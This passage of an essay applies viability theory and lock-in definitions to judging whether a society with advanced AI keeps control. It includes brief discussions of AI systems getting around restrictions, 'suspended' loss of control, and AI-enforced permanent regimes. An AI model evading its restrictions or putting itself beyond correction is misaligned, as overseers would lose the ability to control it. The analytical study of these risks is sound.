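| Dark upstream | Upstream ∩ X<sup>−</sup> | Bad, but people can reach a shelter |
| Sunny abyss | X<sup>+</sup> − Capt<sub>U</sub>(Manageable) − Eddies | Good, but certain to end up bad for good |
| Trench | X − Capt<sub>U</sub>(X<sup>+</sup>) | Bad, and no action leads to a good state |

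*Eddies* are states from which people can keep returning to good conditions but can never stay in them. The full scheme has 13 classes and also covers, for example, worlds that are good now and must go through a bad period, but can reach a shelter afterwards.

Heitzig and colleagues suggest, as an example of a backwater, a "machine world" in which people control nature down to the smallest detail. They can keep this world pleasant indefinitely, but they have changed the ecosystem irreversibly and can never stop managing it.

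### A world with six states

The classes are easier to see in a world with only six possible states. A snapshot scores each state 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad.

| State | Now | If people carry on as usual | What effort can achieve | Snapshot | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Stays at A | No effort needed | 1 | Shelter |
| B | Good | Slips to D | A move straight to A | 1 | Glade |
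| C | Good | Slips to D | Staying at C, or reaching A through D | 1 | Lake |
| D | Bad | Falls to F | A move to A | 0 | Dark upstream |
| E | Good | Falls to F | Nothing, since every option leads to F | 1 | Sunny abyss |
| F | Bad | Stays at F | Nothing | 0 | Trench |

We can find the viability kernel with the Saint-Pierre algorithm, the standard method in the field:

1. List the good states: A, B, C and E.
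2. Cross out any state from which no action leads to a state on the list. E goes, because it leads only to F.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. A can stay where it is, B can move to A, and C can stay at C, so the kernel is A, B and C.

We find the capture basin of A by building up a list instead. B and D can reach A in one step, and C can reach it through D, so the basin is A, B, C and D. If the route must stay in good states, D drops out, and so does C, because its only route to A runs through D.

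The snapshot gives A, B, C and E the same score and puts D below all of them. The classification puts D above E, because people in D can still reach A, while people in E can reach only F.

That ranking depends on what people could do, even if they are unlikely to do it. Greaves's dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow would belong to the dark upstream if its subjects could overthrow it, and so would one with a 99% chance. The classes also leave out how long a state lasts. If E lasted ten thousand comfortable years before falling to F, many people would reasonably prefer it to D. A judge therefore needs probabilities and durations as well as the class.

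At year twenty, Plenty is a sunny abyss because it is good now but parliament can no longer prevent the famine. This assumes that only human choices count as management. The AI systems could presumably leave the farmland alone, and if their choices counted too, Plenty might be a glade. But if a judge wants to know whether people can still steer, it makes more sense to treat whatever people cannot change as part of the default.

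Hardship is harder to place. It scores 4 on the welfare scale and is improving. If the desirable region starts at 5, Hardship is in the dark upstream, assuming it can reach a shelter. If the region starts at 4, Hardship is already in it and might be a shelter, depending on whether the daily work of its voters, courts and engineers counts as carrying on as usual or as management.

### The lake dilemma

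People in C can keep conditions good by constant effort, or they can accept a bad period in D to reach A, where they no longer need the effort. Heitzig and colleagues call this choice between unbroken comfort and eventual safety the *lake dilemma*. If the effort has a 1% chance of failing in any year, it has only about a 37% chance of lasting a century. After a failure, people could still get from D to A, but they would have to act quickly and without preparation.

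One of the paper's examples is a field in which two kinds of plant compete, each changing the soil to suit itself. The farmers need plants to cover more than 65% of the land. At the usual harvest rate, the less productive plant settles at 52%. A quota that halves the harvest raises this to 79%, but the farmers then need the quota forever. The more productive plant covers 79% at the usual rate. To switch to it, the farmers must stop harvesting it while it spreads. For a time during the switch, the soil suits neither plant and cover falls below 65%.

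In what Kittel and colleagues call a time-limited lake, people can keep conditions good forever, but they can stay in the lake only for a limited time. If they put off the choice, they drift into a backwater and can no longer reach the shelter. Conditions do not have to get worse when this happens, so someone who watched only conditions would miss it.

The dilemma assumes that people can survive the bad period. *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) discusses a model of the carbon cycle in which some paths pass through a "desert" state with almost no carbon left on land. The vegetation eventually recovers in the equations, but the paper points out that in reality civilisation would have collapsed and the model would no longer apply. If D destroyed the people or institutions needed to steer, nobody could get from D to A, even if the table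 allowed that move. D would then be a trench and C a backwater, and people in C would have every reason to stay there.

### A test on climate and the world economy

Kittel and colleagues applied the method to a deliberately simple model with three variables: the carbon in the atmosphere above its pre-industrial level, in billions of tonnes; world economic output; and knowledge of renewable energy, which the model measures by past production in gigajoules. Its main rules are:

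- yearly change in carbon = emissions − carbon ÷ 50
- yearly growth of output = 3% − 0.00857% × carbon
- yearly change in knowledge = renewable energy produced − knowledge ÷ 50

Energy use rises in proportion to output. As knowledge accumulates, renewable energy becomes cheaper and supplies a larger share of the total. Climate damage cancels all economic growth when carbon reaches 350.

The desirable region has carbon below 345 and output above its 2000 level of $40 trillion a year. The model has two forms of management. A low-growth policy halves the base growth rate to 1.5%, and an energy-transition policy halves the cost of renewable energy relative to fossil fuel. People can also switch between the policies, which has the same effect as choosing a policy in between.

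The researchers roughly estimated that the world of about 2015 had carbon at 240, output at $70 trillion and knowledge at 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> gigajoules, which is well inside the desirable region. But *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024), a later study of the same model, reports that by default the world moves from there toward a "black" end state, with a stagnant economy that depends entirely on fossil fuel. Carbon settles at 350, just over the limit, and output at about $48 trillion. The alternative is a "green" end state, in which the excess carbon disappears while output and knowledge grow indefinitely.

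The world goes the wrong way because knowledge shrinks. In the equations, at the 2015 values, renewables supply about 1.5% of energy and add about 7 billion gigajoules to knowledge each year, while 10 billion are lost. Under the energy-transition policy, the addition rises to about 14 billion and knowledge starts to grow. The definition of the desirable region doesn't include knowledge, so someone who checked only carbon and output would have approved of this world while the variable that determines its future was shrinking.

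Kittel and colleagues placed the world of 2015 in a time-limited lake. People could promote renewable energy and reach the shelter after breaking one of the limits for a while, or they could hold growth down and stay within the limits forever. With a base growth rate of 2.7%, for instance, carbon settles at 315 and output at about $44 trillion. Climate damage then cancels all further growth, and the green future is out of reach. They calculated that even combining both policies could not bring the world to the shelter without breaking a limit along the way.

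In a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) trained a program to steer the same model by trial and error. It found routes to the green future that never left the desirable region. These routes begin with both policies together and later rely mainly on the energy transition. If knowledge is still too low when that shift happens, the path bends toward the backwater instead. On this evidence, the world of 2015 was in a glade and did not face the lake dilemma.

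*Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the paper, reported the lake without this qualification. In the final version, Kittel and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how finely their algorithm divides the state space, and that the later work suggests a glade. Within the model, the glade has better support because somebody has found a route, which is stronger evidence than a failed search.

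The method also tends to err in a predictable direction for each set. Because it approximates a viability kernel from the outside, a coarse calculation can include states that nobody can save and so give false reassurance. It approximates a capture basin from the inside, so a coarse calculation can also raise a false alarm by leaving out states from which people could reach safety.

### When one set of measurements would be enough

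In the climate model, the future depends only on the present values of the three variables and on what people do next. A judge who knew the equations and the available policies could work out the class of the world by measuring those values on a single day, and past trends would add no information. Similarly, in the six-state world, anyone who has the table and knows that the world is in E can tell that it will end in F.

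A judge can therefore assess the world's trajectory from present measurements alone, if they cover every variable that drives the future and the judge knows how those variables change over time. The judge must still work out where the present state leads, not just score how good it is now. When chance plays a part, the present state determines the probabilities of different futures instead of a single path.

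The list of variables has to be complete, and it is easy to leave something out. Heitzig and colleagues give the example of a boat whose crew can change its acceleration at once but not its speed, so the speed has to be part of the state. A photograph of two boats 100 metres upstream of a waterfall would not show that one is moving away from the edge at two metres a second and the other toward it. Heitzig and colleagues also include quantities that change slowly and, if the rules vary with time, the date. For a society with advanced AI, the list might include how the systems would behave if nobody could shut them down, which can't be determined from income or life expectancy.

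Much of the dispute between snapshots and trajectories is therefore a practical one about unmeasured variables and unknown dynamics. Trends help because they can stand in for something nobody measured directly. For example, two photographs of the boats taken a second apart would reveal their speeds.

Strnad and colleagues tested how much missing information matters, using a larger model with seven variables. When their program had data only on population, capital and renewable knowledge, it eventually succeeded about as often as when it had data on all seven, although it took much longer to learn. Random measurement errors could do far more harm. The success with hidden variables is encouraging, but the program had up to 10,000 practice runs and rewards that depended on its true distance from the limits, while a society gets only one run and isn't told that distance.

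Unknown dynamics are a separate problem. Two people can agree on every measurement in Plenty and still disagree about whether parliament could regain control. Alvarez and colleagues address this with a *guaranteed* viability kernel. Each member of a group contributes a model of how the system works, and the kernel contains only the states from which one shared policy can keep conditions acceptable under every model. The members don't have to agree on whose model is right, but each added model can shrink the kernel, and one very pessimistic member can empty it. The method is therefore cautious and prone to false alarms.

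### Chance shocks and the word "forever"

The viability kernel requires a world to stay acceptable forever, which is too strict if accidents can happen. Suppose A has a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that sends it to F. A then has about a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. No policy can guarantee that A stays good forever, so a judge who demanded a guarantee would have to put A in the same class as E.

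Heitzig and colleagues exclude the edges of each region so that a tiny disturbance cannot push the world across a boundary, though a large shock still could. They also suggest that "a sufficiently long planning horizon" could replace "for all times". Kittel and colleagues leave systems with chance events to future work.

Hellmann and colleagues replace "forever" with a date. Their *survivability* is the share of the desirable region from which a system stays desirable until time t:

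S(t) = volume of starting states that stay in X<sup>+</sup> until t ÷ volume of X<sup>+</sup>

A researcher can estimate survivability by drawing 10,000 desirable states at random and running the model from each for a century. If 7,300 runs never leave the desirable region, the survivability is 0.73. The measure assumes a single shock, at the start, and does not compare policies. To judge how AI has turned out, we would want the highest probability, under any available policy, that the world stays acceptable until a given date. Over a century, A would score about 0.90, and E would score 0 if it falls to F within that time. The specimen verdict similarly requires a 90% chance of continued control until 2100, but its panel estimates what will happen rather than the best that could happen.

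Judging a path over a finite period can miss later failures. In the larger model that Strnad and colleagues used, successful paths often settled down after about a hundred years. Some paths that seemed settled broke a limit much later, so the researchers ran the model for up to 500 years. Partway through its training, the program often used no management between years 20 and 60. A judge who looked only at the first sixty years would have approved, because the simulated world stayed within its limits for decades before breaking the carbon limit after year 100.

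### Choosing the desirable region and the available actions

The mathematics does not determine which states are desirable. In 2016, Heitzig and colleagues described the Earth as already in the dark region, because it had probably crossed the planetary boundaries (proposed limits on human pressure on the environment) for climate and for the health of the biosphere. A year later, Kittel and colleagues placed it well inside the sunny region, using a model that left out the biosphere and set the carbon dioxide boundary at 450 parts per million. The strict boundary was 350, with a zone of uncertainty up to 450, and the actual concentration was about 400.

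Moving the line can also change what people ought to do. If the farmers in the plant example needed only 45% cover instead of 65%, the less productive plant would be acceptable at 52% without a quota, and the lake would become a shelter. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023), which uses the same climate model as Kittel and colleagues, sets the carbon limit at 600 instead of 345. If it measures carbon in the same way, the black end state, at 350, is well within that limit.

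Alvarez and colleagues count a state as desirable only if everyone in the group accepts it, so they don't have to choose between people's standards. This protects minorities, but there may be no state that everyone accepts. Heitzig and colleagues concede that the real world doesn't divide as sharply as their classes do, but maintain that the classes still differ in kind, since being able to reach safety is not just more comfort. A judge could repeat the classification with several reasonable lines between desirable and undesirable states and report where the result changes.

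The judge must also decide which actions are available. In the climate model, the backwater disappears if politicians are unwilling to hold base growth below about 2.95%. People can then return to the desirable region repeatedly but cannot stay there. Whether a world counts as manageable can therefore depend on what its voters will accept as well as on its physics.

### No tested model of a society after AI

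Climate researchers have measurements and well-established physics, but the model in these studies has only three variables, and some of its settings are guesses. Kittel and colleagues found no reliable source for how quickly knowledge of renewable energy fades, so they used the length of a working life. Adding variables soon makes the calculation impractical. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points with three variables and 10<sup>20</sup> with ten.

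No validated model exists for a society with advanced AI. Researchers have no agreed list of variables, no tested equations for how AI systems, voters and companies would affect one another, and no reliable account of what people could still do if things went wrong. A viability kernel computed for such a society would therefore mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever computed it.

An expert panel can still ask the questions behind the classes. Would conditions stay acceptable if everyone carried on as they do now? If not, could people keep them acceptable, and for how long? Could people reach a state that would stay acceptable without that effort, and would they have to go through a bad period to get there?

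## Testing whether the future is already locked in

To say whether a world can still reach safety, a panel has to know which options have already closed. An option can close years before anyone suffers from its loss. In Plenty, parliament lost the power to change the AI systems' instructions sometime between years eight and twenty. It might have happened when a software update cancelled the last access keys that ministers held. Incomes, health and satisfaction would have been the same the next day. To detect such an event, the panel needs a definition of lock-in that doesn't depend on visible change, and a way to measure it.

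### Persistence or a fall in uncertainty

Under the most obvious definition, a feature of the world is locked in if it stays within chosen error bounds over a long period. The bounds allow for small changes, so a constitution could count as the same after a few minor amendments. Anyone with good records can apply this definition, but only once the period is over. If "long" means a thousand years, nobody could confirm before 3050 that something was locked in from 2050. Persistence also doesn't prove that a feature was hard to change. A law might survive for centuries because nobody tried to repeal it.

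*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) uses a definition that a judge could apply at the time of judging. A feature becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run form is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. The paper's examples include human extinction and a wave of space settlement in which many independent groups leave in different directions and nobody can ever coordinate them again. In the settlement example, only the lack of a common authority is permanent, and the settlers' lives may keep changing.

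They worry most about *global value lock-in*, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before and are very unlikely to adopt any others. A few million years would be long enough to count as lock-in.

The definition must specify whose uncertainty counts. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, but who still can't predict effectively random things such as the weather. Using this observer separates changes in the world from changes in what people know. If historians discover in 2090 that a regime has been unshakeable since 2040, the public's uncertainty falls in 2090, but the lock-in happened in 2040. A real panel can only guess what the observer would think, and its guesses will be worst when somebody is hiding the truth, as in Greaves's secret dictatorship.

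*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes lock-in as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it requires deciding who has which options. Suppose a government builds AI officials that dislike a certain reform. They have the power to carry it out but never will, so it is unclear whether the reform is possible.

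In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) similarly worries that the term "lock-in" suggests a trap, when he thinks some of the most important cases involve rulers who could change society but never do. Definitions based on persistence have trouble with a society in an endless cycle of boom and bust, because it is always changing. They also miss events that shape the future without making it permanent. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the creation of aligned superintelligence, the winner's form of government might later change dramatically, but which country had won could still affect how good the distant future is.

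MacAskill considers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best he knows. However, no clear line separates "notable" uncertainty from the ordinary kind, so he prefers to speak of *persistent path-dependence*, which comes in degrees. An effect has it under three conditions:

- it could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently
- we should expect it to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime
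- it changes how good we should expect even the very distant future to be

He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He doesn't derive the figure, so it is best read as an informed guess.

### Measuring what has closed

Information theory measures uncertainty in *bits*. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, the uncertainty is

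H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose that four value systems are equally likely to guide society in the long run. The uncertainty is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. Supporters of one system then gain control of the AI that runs the courts and the army. The observer now gives their values a 97% chance of lasting and each of the others 1%. The remaining uncertainty is

0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.24 bits.

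About 88% of the uncertainty is gone. Nobody's wealth or health has changed since the day before, so a snapshot criterion gives the same score.

The result depends on how the panel lists the possible futures. If it divides the winning system into 16 equally likely variants and leaves the other three whole, the uncertainty rises from 3 bits before the event to about 4.1 afterwards. If it divides each of the four systems into 16, the uncertainty falls from 6 bits to about 4.2. The panel should therefore settle the list before it looks at the event, and separate only those futures whose differences matter.

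A measure in bits also leaves out what each future is worth. Variance depends on these values, because it is their average squared distance from the mean. Suppose four futures, worth 0, 40, 60 and 100, are equally likely, and an event rules out two of them.

| Futures that remain | Bits | Expected value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 40, 60 and 100 | 2 | 50 | 1,300 |
| 0 and 100 | 1 | 50 | 2,500 |
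| 40 and 60 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 0 and 60 | 1 | 30 | 900 |
| 40 and 100 | 1 | 70 | 900 |

Removing the two middle futures halves the bits but almost doubles the variance. Fewer futures are possible, but more depends on which one happens. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this kind of world Dichotomy. The last two rows have the same bits and variance, but most people would much prefer the last row. A judge should therefore report the expected value alongside any measure of uncertainty.

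The table also helps to interpret MacAskill's estimate, which is about *expected* variance, the average over all the ways the century could turn out. That average can't rise, although the variance can rise after a particular event. If a coin toss will leave either 0 and 100 or 40 and 60 as the possible values, the average remaining variance is (2,500 + 100) ÷ 2 = 1,300, the same as before the toss. If the toss will instead leave either 0 and 60 or 40 and 100, the variance will be 900 either way, a fall of 31%, and the expected value will move 20 points up or down. His estimate that expected variance will fall by about a third therefore implies that this century will make the future substantially better or worse, as well as more settled.

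### How a feature could become permanent

Rulers have often tried to lock in the future and have usually failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century. Finnveden and colleagues attribute the instability of past states to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology and internal rebellion. They argue that AGI could weaken all four causes.

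A dominant government could train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it authority over police and military robots, and store copies of it in many places. If officials suspected that the working systems had drifted from their goals, they could reload the original and ask for its judgement. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Copying also protects the stored values from random damage. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most copies are corrupted is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five.

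Very long lives could have a similar effect, because a ruler who never aged, or who uploaded a copy of his mind, would never need a successor. The evidence on how much death matters is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

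A regime might also design its successors. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that it would be much easier to guarantee the loyalty of AI supporters than of human ones. If rulers could choose the preferences of future citizens too, they would not need a secret police, and an honest opinion poll would show overwhelming support. A judge could then learn very little from measures of satisfaction about whether people were free to change course.

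Concentrated power would remove outside pressure on the regime, since no rival could conquer it or embarrass it by doing better. MacAskill expects that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, would probably make one country or alliance far stronger than the rest. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he puts the chance of such an explosion starting within ten years at over one in three.

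Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing values and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure that AI systems would keep their intended goals while learning about a changing world, because nobody can yet rule out every source of drift. They mostly argue that such institutions are feasible, and say much less about whether anyone will build them.

### Lock-in escape velocity

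A regime doesn't need to start with the technology for permanent control. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make a further 20 years very likely, then use those 20 years to do the same for another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, because the leaders add time in power faster than it runs out. The three periods add up to 70 years, and ten periods that kept doubling in this way would add up to 10,230 years.

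Whether this makes the regime permanent depends on how the risk of failure changes over time. If every ten-year step has a 5% chance of failing, the regime has about a 60% chance of completing ten steps, but it will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 5% and its leaders halve it after each step, the regime has about a 90% chance of lasting forever. In both cases it has a 95% chance of surviving the first decade, so a judge who looked only that far ahead could not tell them apart.

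The point of no return may therefore come well before anyone has the means of permanent control. MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to begin such a process, and suggests that the American founders might have done so. Some of the liberal values in their constitution have lasted for over 250 years, and AI-enforced institutions could one day preserve them for much longer.

Finnveden and colleagues also expect that a society could become stable gradually and from ordinary motives, perhaps without any sharp moment of lock-in. If AI made wars and shifts of power happen much faster, leaders might need far more stable institutions just to live out their natural lives. Once they had built those institutions, a little more effort might make them last for centuries.

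A judge could watch for this by asking experts every few years until what year the people in power can expect to keep it. In MacAskill's example, the expected end date is year 10 at the start, year 30 when asked in year 10, and year 70 when asked in year 30. An end date that keeps moving away faster than time passes is a warning sign, even if each forecast looks modest.

### Who could reverse it, and would they?

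Nobody can calculate the bits for a real society with much precision. A judge can instead take one arrangement, such as AI control of the farms, and ask who could reverse it, what they would have to give up to do it, whether they would want to, and whether they are becoming less able to.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check the answers. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People who have control can change their goals, notice what is happening, decide and act. They also have the capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and their subordinates work toward compatible goals. A parliament fails this test if it can order a shutdown but learns whether it worked only from the AI system's own reports, because it can't reliably notice what is happening.

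Chin and colleagues insist on specifying who has control and at what level. The *Titanic* could stay afloat with four flooded compartments, so its crew could have lost control of four and still reached New York, but the iceberg opened five. Similarly, a country might safely lose control of one AI system in a warehouse, but not of every system that distributes food.

Reversal can become more damaging even if no AI system tries to protect itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that dependence on a process can keep it going even when no single AI model runs continuously. If a ministry has dismissed everyone who knew how to plan a harvest, switching off the planning system could cause a famine. The paper also warns against judging danger by duration, since a brief action can have lasting consequences while a process that runs for years may stay within tight limits.

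An outsider can't easily judge whether people would want to reverse an arrangement. They may keep it because they have examined the alternatives and still approve, or because somebody has designed or manipulated them to approve. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to persuasion. An outsider can at least find out whether critics can speak freely and whether anyone in power has recently changed their mind after hearing them.

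| Question about AI control of the farms | Plenty, year eight | Plenty, year twenty | Hardship, year twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could reverse it? | Parliament | Nobody | Engineers, under an elected government |
| At what cost? | Perhaps one poor harvest | No price would be enough | More shortages in a country that already rations food |
| Would they want to? | No, because incomes are rising | Makes no difference | Probably, if the systems failed |
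| Is the ability shrinking? | Yes | It has gone | Not so far |

The year-eight column is the most useful, because people could still act on it.

### Vulnerable before anything has gone wrong

In a report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a *state of vulnerability*. A society is in this state when a capable AI system has, or could obtain by itself, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They compare this state to a bomb that nobody has yet ignited.

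People might cause a loss of control themselves, for example by giving an AI system broad powers over a military network to keep up with a rival. An AI system might also cause it by getting around its restrictions. Stix and colleagues call the loss of control "suspended" if it is going to happen but hasn't yet, perhaps because the system is still gathering resources or because safeguards are holding it back. People may not know why it hasn't happened yet, or even that it is going to happen.

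Losing control doesn't always cause harm immediately either. Chin and colleagues point out that people in a house with a broken thermostat won't necessarily freeze. A snapshot on a mild day would show them comfortable. Control can also return, as when a driver skids on a wet road, recovers and arrives safely.

Stix and colleagues argue that commercial and military pressure will probably lead society into the vulnerable state, and that a trigger will then almost certainly occur eventually. But they don't estimate the yearly risk, and disaster isn't inevitable if people can keep reducing that risk quickly enough. They recommend layers of testing, monitoring and emergency planning to hold off loss of control indefinitely. They add that every change in an AI system's abilities or permissions alters the risk, so a favourable assessment soon goes out of date.

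A vulnerable society isn't necessarily locked in, and a test for lock-in could even be misleading. Suppose the chance of ruin is 2% before a government gives AI systems control of its army and 30% afterwards. The uncertainty rises from 0.14 bits to 0.88, so the future looks more open. But if ruin is worth 0 and survival 100, the expected value falls from 98 to 70, which correctly reflects the greater danger.

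### Hanson's doubts about permanent values

MacAskill argued in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that AGI could let those in power fix their values indefinitely. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality would not give a ruler stable values or control of the world. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, and their values often change. Software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots". Many immortal beings could also keep competing with each other. Hanson thought only one of MacAskill's scenarios could plausibly lead to a permanent takeover, the one in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity combined. He considered that scenario unlikely.

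The later work answers some of these objections. Organisations change partly because their members do, but an AI-run institution could keep consulting an unchanged original. MacAskill's 2025 essay describes routes that need no single dominant AI, such as binding treaties between countries, or a world in which defence is so much easier than attack that nobody can take anyone else's territory. The point about software is harder to answer. Programs often stop working because everything around them changes, and a perfectly preserved constitution might make no sense in a world its designers never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could halt philosophical or even technological progress to avoid such situations. That would make its values more stable, but might leave it unable to deal with new dangers.

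Hanson also expects any power that dominates the Earth to meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens could end a lock-in, which is one reason they consider a few million years long enough to count as lock-in. This makes little difference to someone judging the next few centuries.

In his book, MacAskill calls on humanity to preserve a variety of values, stop any one country from becoming too dominant, and ideally hold the long reflection. Hanson's most practical objection is that an authority strong enough to enforce this could itself freeze values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such an authority than under open competition. MacAskill had acknowledged a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. But acknowledging the paradox doesn't solve it, so a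 judge should also ask who could reverse the protective authority.

### Do the effects wash out?

Other critics doubt that anything people do now has predictable effects on the distant future. *Summary the scope of longtermism* describes an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad, who points to heavily bombed cities in Japan and Vietnam. Researchers found no effect on population size, poverty rates or consumption half a century later. This is a good reason not to assume that visible damage is permanent. It is weaker evidence about lock-in, because those cities were in countries that wanted to rebuild them, whereas an entrenched regime would actively prevent recovery. Some studies of other events have found long-term effects.

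Schwitzgebel goes further in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, arguing that nobody can justifiably believe that an action available today will have a non-negligible good influence a billion years from now. He thinks we can't even say whether a nuclear war would be more likely to have bad or good consequences that far ahead.

Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, argues that an action makes a lasting difference only if both the state it brings about and the state that would otherwise have existed persist. If a reform would have happened a century later anyway, its effect lasts only a century. Even human extinction might not make a lasting difference, because another civilisation could replace ours. MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that, if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none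 did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our region of space. That leaves at most about a 25% chance that the region stays empty. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears.

Tarsney finds it more plausible that we lack the knowledge to change society permanently than that we lack the power. Some features of society may be open to permanent change now, but people may be unable to tell which. *Surely "lock-in" implies stability and persistence?* discusses the possibility that civilisations wander unpredictably between states of high and low value. If they do, someone could lock in a civilisation's existence without making the future better on average.

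*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) responds by focusing on the choice between persistent states. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* explains that it is enough to know that the world could soon enter one of several states that tend to last, and that some are better than others. A detailed forecast of the far future isn't needed. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves wildly while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. Finnveden and colleagues add that if society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually.

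The main question is whether the chance of reversal falls over time. If an arrangement has a 1% chance of reversal in every century, it has a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years but almost no chance of lasting a million. If the chance starts at 1% and halves each century, the arrangement has about a 98% chance of lasting forever. Past centuries are evidence for a fairly constant chance. The mechanisms MacAskill describes are reasons to expect it to fall, but nobody has tested them. In Tarsney's models, the case for focusing on the far future looks strong for anyone who simply maximises expected value, but on some plausible assumptions it relies on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

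Someone judging how AI has turned out can leave much of this dispute unresolved. Plenty runs out of food in sixty years, so its parliament's loss of control matters even if every trace of that loss disappears within a thousand years.

### Lock-in can be good

A fall in uncertainty isn't bad in itself. If an event rules out only the worst of the four futures in the earlier table, the worlds worth 40, 60 and 100 remain, each with a probability of one third. Uncertainty falls from 2 bits to about 1.6 and variance falls from 1,300 to 622, but the expected value rises from 50 to 67.

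Finnveden and colleagues suggest people might want to make some basic human rights permanent. Some stability may even be necessary, since a society that can always change everything can also adopt terrible values and lock them in. Finnveden and colleagues find it plausible that a good institution would resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. MacAskill's viatopia similarly includes arrangements that nobody can easily overturn.

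People with good intentions could still lock in the future. MacAskill warns that once people can design their successors, they may entrench the moral views of their own time without a dictator forcing them to. This matters because moral progress may depend partly on new generations who don't inherit all of their parents' beliefs.

Hardship could try to protect its main advantage by permanently requiring every AI system that runs an essential service to obey a shutdown order from an elected government. Later voters would still be able to choose almost any policy and correct mistakes. But if Hardship used an AI system to enforce the rule, somebody would have to be able to correct that system when it misread an order. Otherwise, the enforcing system itself would be permanently beyond human control.

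## Choosing indicators that show direction

To tell whether people are losing the ability to change course, a judge has to measure something more than once. The simplest thing to measure repeatedly is a *level*, such as life expectancy, which is 62 in Hardship. A *rate of change* is how fast the level changes, which here is four months a year. A *stock* is something that builds up or runs down and that later welfare depends on, such as the number of engineers who can run the power grid by hand.

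A recent trend in welfare can be a poor guide to the future, because people can raise welfare for years by using up a stock of skills or resources. For example, a hospital that lets an AI system diagnose its patients might see survival improve every year while the number of doctors who can make a diagnosis unaided falls from 200 to 120 and then to 40, because new recruits never learn how. Counting those doctors would show that the hospital is losing the ability to manage without the system, which can't be seen in the survival figures.

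Something similar could happen to a whole society's knowledge. MIT summarises a model in which AI gives people such good answers that they have less reason to learn. Because their learning adds to a shared stock of general knowledge, that stock shrinks. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off on balance, while very accurate AI leaves them worse off, and there can be a tipping point if general knowledge falls too low. The result is theoretical, and nobody has shown that any real society is near such a point, but it shows how people could get better answers while the knowledge behind those answers declines.

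A falling stock isn't always a bad sign. Bostrom's climbing rocket burns fuel faster than the hovering one, but it gains height. Anyone judging the trajectory therefore needs to know what people gained by using up the stock.

### Present well-being and the wealth behind it

Economists faced this problem before it came up for AI. In 2008 the French government asked Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on measuring economic performance and social progress. Their 2009 report recommended assessing present well-being separately from sustainability, which is whether that well-being can last. The commission said that combining the two in one index would be like merging a car's speed and remaining fuel into one number, which would be no use to the driver. For sustainability, it recommended a small set of indicators based on changes in the stocks of resources that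 well-being depends on, with separate physical measures of environmental damage.

Plenty and Hardship show what can go wrong with a combined index. Plenty scores 9 for welfare and Hardship scores 4, and we can give them 0 and 8 for control over their AI systems. With equal weights, Plenty gets 4.5 and Hardship gets 6. If welfare counts for 70%, Plenty gets 6.3 and Hardship gets 5.2. The choice of weights determines which world ranks higher, and a reader who sees only the totals can't tell why.

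*Genuine savings* is a measure of the sustainability side. It is what a country invests in all its forms of capital minus what it uses up:

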